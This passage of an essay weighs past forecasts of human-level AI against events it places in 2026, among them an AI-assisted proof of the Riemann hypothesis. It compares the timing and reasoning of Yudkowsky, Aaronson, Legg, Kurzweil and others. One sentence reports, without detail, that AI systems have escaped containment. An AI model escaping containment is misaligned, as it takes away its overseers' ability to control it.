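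Confirming Aaronson's estimate of a few thousand years would take that long, but people can already check how well it predicted events after 2009. Suppose somebody in 2009 thought Aaronson and Yudkowsky equally likely to be right. Suppose also that AI had a 10% chance of helping to prove the Riemann hypothesis by 2026 if Yudkowsky was right, and a 1% chance if Aaronson was. The proof should then move that person from even odds to ten to one in Yudkowsky's favour. These percentages are guesses, but it is hard to choose plausible ones that favour Aaronson.

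### The Riemann hypothesis as a forecasting problem

In a 2013 essay for MIRI, Muehlhauser argued that nobody could predict when human-level AI would arrive. He wrote that AI probably needed "fundamental mathematical insights", which are very hard to predict, and compared the missing ideas to David Hilbert's list of unsolved mathematical problems. One of his examples was the Riemann hypothesis, which Armstrong and Sotala had also used in 2012 and which was proved in 2026.

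Forecasters did badly right up to the announcement. In July 2026 the forecast on the site Metaculus was still for a solution in the 2040s. In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) described an attempt in which Claude failed to prove the hypothesis but made progress on a related problem. Just before the announcement, the Metaculus forecast had moved only to 2035. Mowshowitz cautions that many people on the site don't update their predictions often, so the real expectation was probably somewhat earlier, but still well after 2026. He also cites Claude's own forecast of a 0.05% chance of a proof within 40 days.

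Aaronson (2026) recalls in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that somebody asked him at dinner the night before the news whether an AI proof was still several years away. He answered that nobody should be sure of such things anymore.

Muehlhauser was right that nobody could predict the proof, but he used it to explain why AI might take a long time. AI became capable of working on the problem before mathematicians had solved it. This case is evidence against the view that forecasts of breakthroughs are always too early, though one case can't show that they are usually too late.

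### What the forecasters and critics say now

Shane Legg has hardly changed his date. In a recent interview he again gave an even chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028, and The Decoder reports that he expects "full AGI" three to six years later. Full AGI would also cover exceptional achievements, such as developing new scientific theories or composing symphonies. He would count a system as AGI only if it passed tests of all typical human cognitive tasks and teams of people with full access to it then searched for months without finding a weak point. In 2009 he predicted that sceptics would deny AGI when it came, and this test would give them a fair chance to prove their case.

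Legg also helped write a DeepMind paper on measuring progress towards AGI, which lists ten mental faculties, including perception. Fortune (2026) described the paper in March, during a dispute about whether AGI had already arrived. The dispute followed remarks by Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia. Some critics told the magazine that companies like the term AGI because it is so poorly defined that they can easily claim great progress.

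In his 2024 book *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil kept his earlier dates of 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the Singularity.

Aaronson has changed his mind more than anyone else in this history. In *On being wrong about AI*, he admitted in 2023 that he should have taken the possibility of rapid change more seriously. He had thought of "thousands of years" as a way to express radical uncertainty, since nobody could reliably project any trend to human-level AI. He decided that his mistake was to demand evidence from people who expected dramatic change but not from people who expected none. In September 2026 he went much further, writing that the Singularity "has already started" but is very unevenly distributed, and that Yudkowsky had been right about the greatest challenge of their lifetimes.

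Aaronson justified this by recalling that twenty years earlier, many sceptics had told people to wake them when AI systems escaped from their containment or solved Millennium Prize Problems. Both had now happened, and he thought that anyone who had set those conditions should keep to them. This is a good reply to people who keep moving the threshold, but it doesn't show that human-level AI exists, because the sceptics had named these events as warning signs, not as a definition.

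Yudkowsky still avoids giving a year. In a statement that Mowshowitz quotes, he said people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance more often than any other mathematical result as a sign of dangerously advanced AI. He expects the methods behind the proof to work for anything that people can definitely test, including improvements to AI. Epoch AI's study suggests that applying them to AI improvements is harder than he implies. Researchers can test a new training method, yet the models failed to find a good one. But METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speedup probably came from AI helping with the research.

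Other well-known researchers still expect a long wait. Andrew Ng, who belonged to the AAAI panel that doubted an intelligence explosion in 2009, said in February 2026 that AGI was decades away. According to PYMNTS's *AI Pioneer Andrew Ng Expects Decades-Long Wait For AGI*, he defines AGI as AI that can do all the intellectual work a person can, including learning to drive. That is close to the institute's definition, so Ng can expect decades more work without denying what AI has done in mathematics. He gave his estimate before the autumn's results. Marcus wrote after them and still denied that AGI had arrived, because the proof had depended on Alpöge. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) notes that people still choose the problems, supply the first strategies and interpret the answers.

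Some of the remaining disagreement is about what counts as AGI. If a machine did most office work in 2030, Ng and Legg could still disagree about whether it was AGI. But they also disagree about how fast AI will acquire the abilities it lacks, which a better definition would not settle.

### The expected route and the actual one

Events up to 2026 have borne out Yudkowsky's timing better than his account of how AI would arrive. In his debate with Hanson, he said that he and his colleagues had imagined "a brain in a box in a basement". They pictured a small team, much like the AGI projects of 2008, combining some deep insights of its own with published research to write a program clever enough to reprogram itself. *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* recounts that in 2001 the institute was developing a programming language called Flare for building such a program. Garfinkel, who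 wrote the review, saw little sign that Yudkowsky's technical work from those years had been useful in developing AI.

Large companies built the leading systems of 2026 instead, training neural networks on enormous datasets with far more computing power than any small team could afford. No single insight turned a useless program into a powerful one. Scott Alexander illustrated the kind of jump that people in the circle feared by describing an AI that is as clever as a cow on 1 January and has proved the Riemann hypothesis by 1 February. In reality, ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, language models reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, and the Riemann proof came sixteen months later.

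Some of Yudkowsky's reasons for expecting a basement project had merit. He had argued that the human genome fits in less than a gigabyte, that the brain does not look very complicated compared with large computer programs, and that a fairly small change in design separates people from chimpanzees. All three suggest that the basic design of an intelligent system could be simple. Mikhail Belkin, who studies the theory of machine learning, expressed a similar view in a comment on Aaronson's 2023 essay, writing that researchers had vastly overestimated both their own theoretical understanding and the complexity of human intelligence. But Yudkowsky wrongly assumed that a simple design would also need little computing power. Modern networks have fairly simple designs but are extremely expensive to train.

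Hanson did better on this point. He had argued that Yudkowsky was underrating computing power and "content", meaning what a system knows, and both have been central to recent progress. But he did not foresee deep learning and expected whole brain emulation to come first.

Aaronson was wrong about the timing of AI progress but partly right about how it would happen. In 2009 he doubted that a few people in a basement would solve the problem. Defending his younger self in 2023, he pointed out that nobody had found the revolutionary "key" that Yudkowsky seemed to expect. A reader told him that he had been wrong for the right reasons, while Yudkowsky had been right for the wrong ones. This is too kind to Aaronson. He had also expected machines to match ants and then frogs before they matched people, but AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis before anyone had built a robot that could look after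 itself as well as a frog.

If a forecaster gets the date roughly right but the method wrong, the credit they deserve depends on how much the forecast relied on that method. Suppose that in 2010 somebody gave a 30% chance that a small team would build human-level AI by 2050, a 20% chance that brain emulation would produce it, and a 5% chance that some other method would. If these are independent, the total chance is 1 − (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.95), or 47%. If human-level AI then arrives in 2035 by another method, the total looks good, but the forecaster had given the method that worked only a 5% chance. Somebody who gave the same 47% because there were many possible methods, and one would probably succeed, would deserve more credit.

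By this standard, Yudkowsky's 2001 forecast deserves no credit, since he got both the date and the route wrong. His forecast of "one to ten decades" deserves some, because although he had a favourite route, he relied on several when he argued with Shulman in 2013, including continued progress in machine learning. Muehlhauser and Salamon deserve more, because they based their claim about the century on how little anyone knew and on the variety of things that might speed AI up. Favouring the wrong route does little to weaken that kind of argument.

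Kurzweil predicted the growth of computing power well, and that growth made the new systems possible. But he also expected the software to come from studying the brain, and it mostly did not. Peter Norvig of Google commented on Aaronson's 2023 essay that some of Kurzweil's predictions seemed to rest on little more than the assumption that everything follows an exponential curve. Norvig added that many of them had nevertheless come true and that Kurzweil had a better record than he did. He was undecided but leaning towards trusting Kurzweil. That is reasonable for questions about computing, where Kurzweil's method has a track record. The same record is a weaker reason to trust his date of 2045 for the Singularity, which depends on an arbitrary threshold he chose.

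Legg came closest on both the date and the route. He guessed in 2009 that within ten years machine learning would produce something able to do the work of the brain's cortex. In 2011 he told Kruel that once a human-level system existed, the people who understood it, rather than the machine itself, would probably scale it up well beyond human ability. He was wrong to think that computing power would soon stop being an obstacle, and his date may yet prove too early. Dozens of people published forecasts, so at least one date was likely to be close by luck. His account of the route is better evidence that he understood the problem, because far fewer people got that right.
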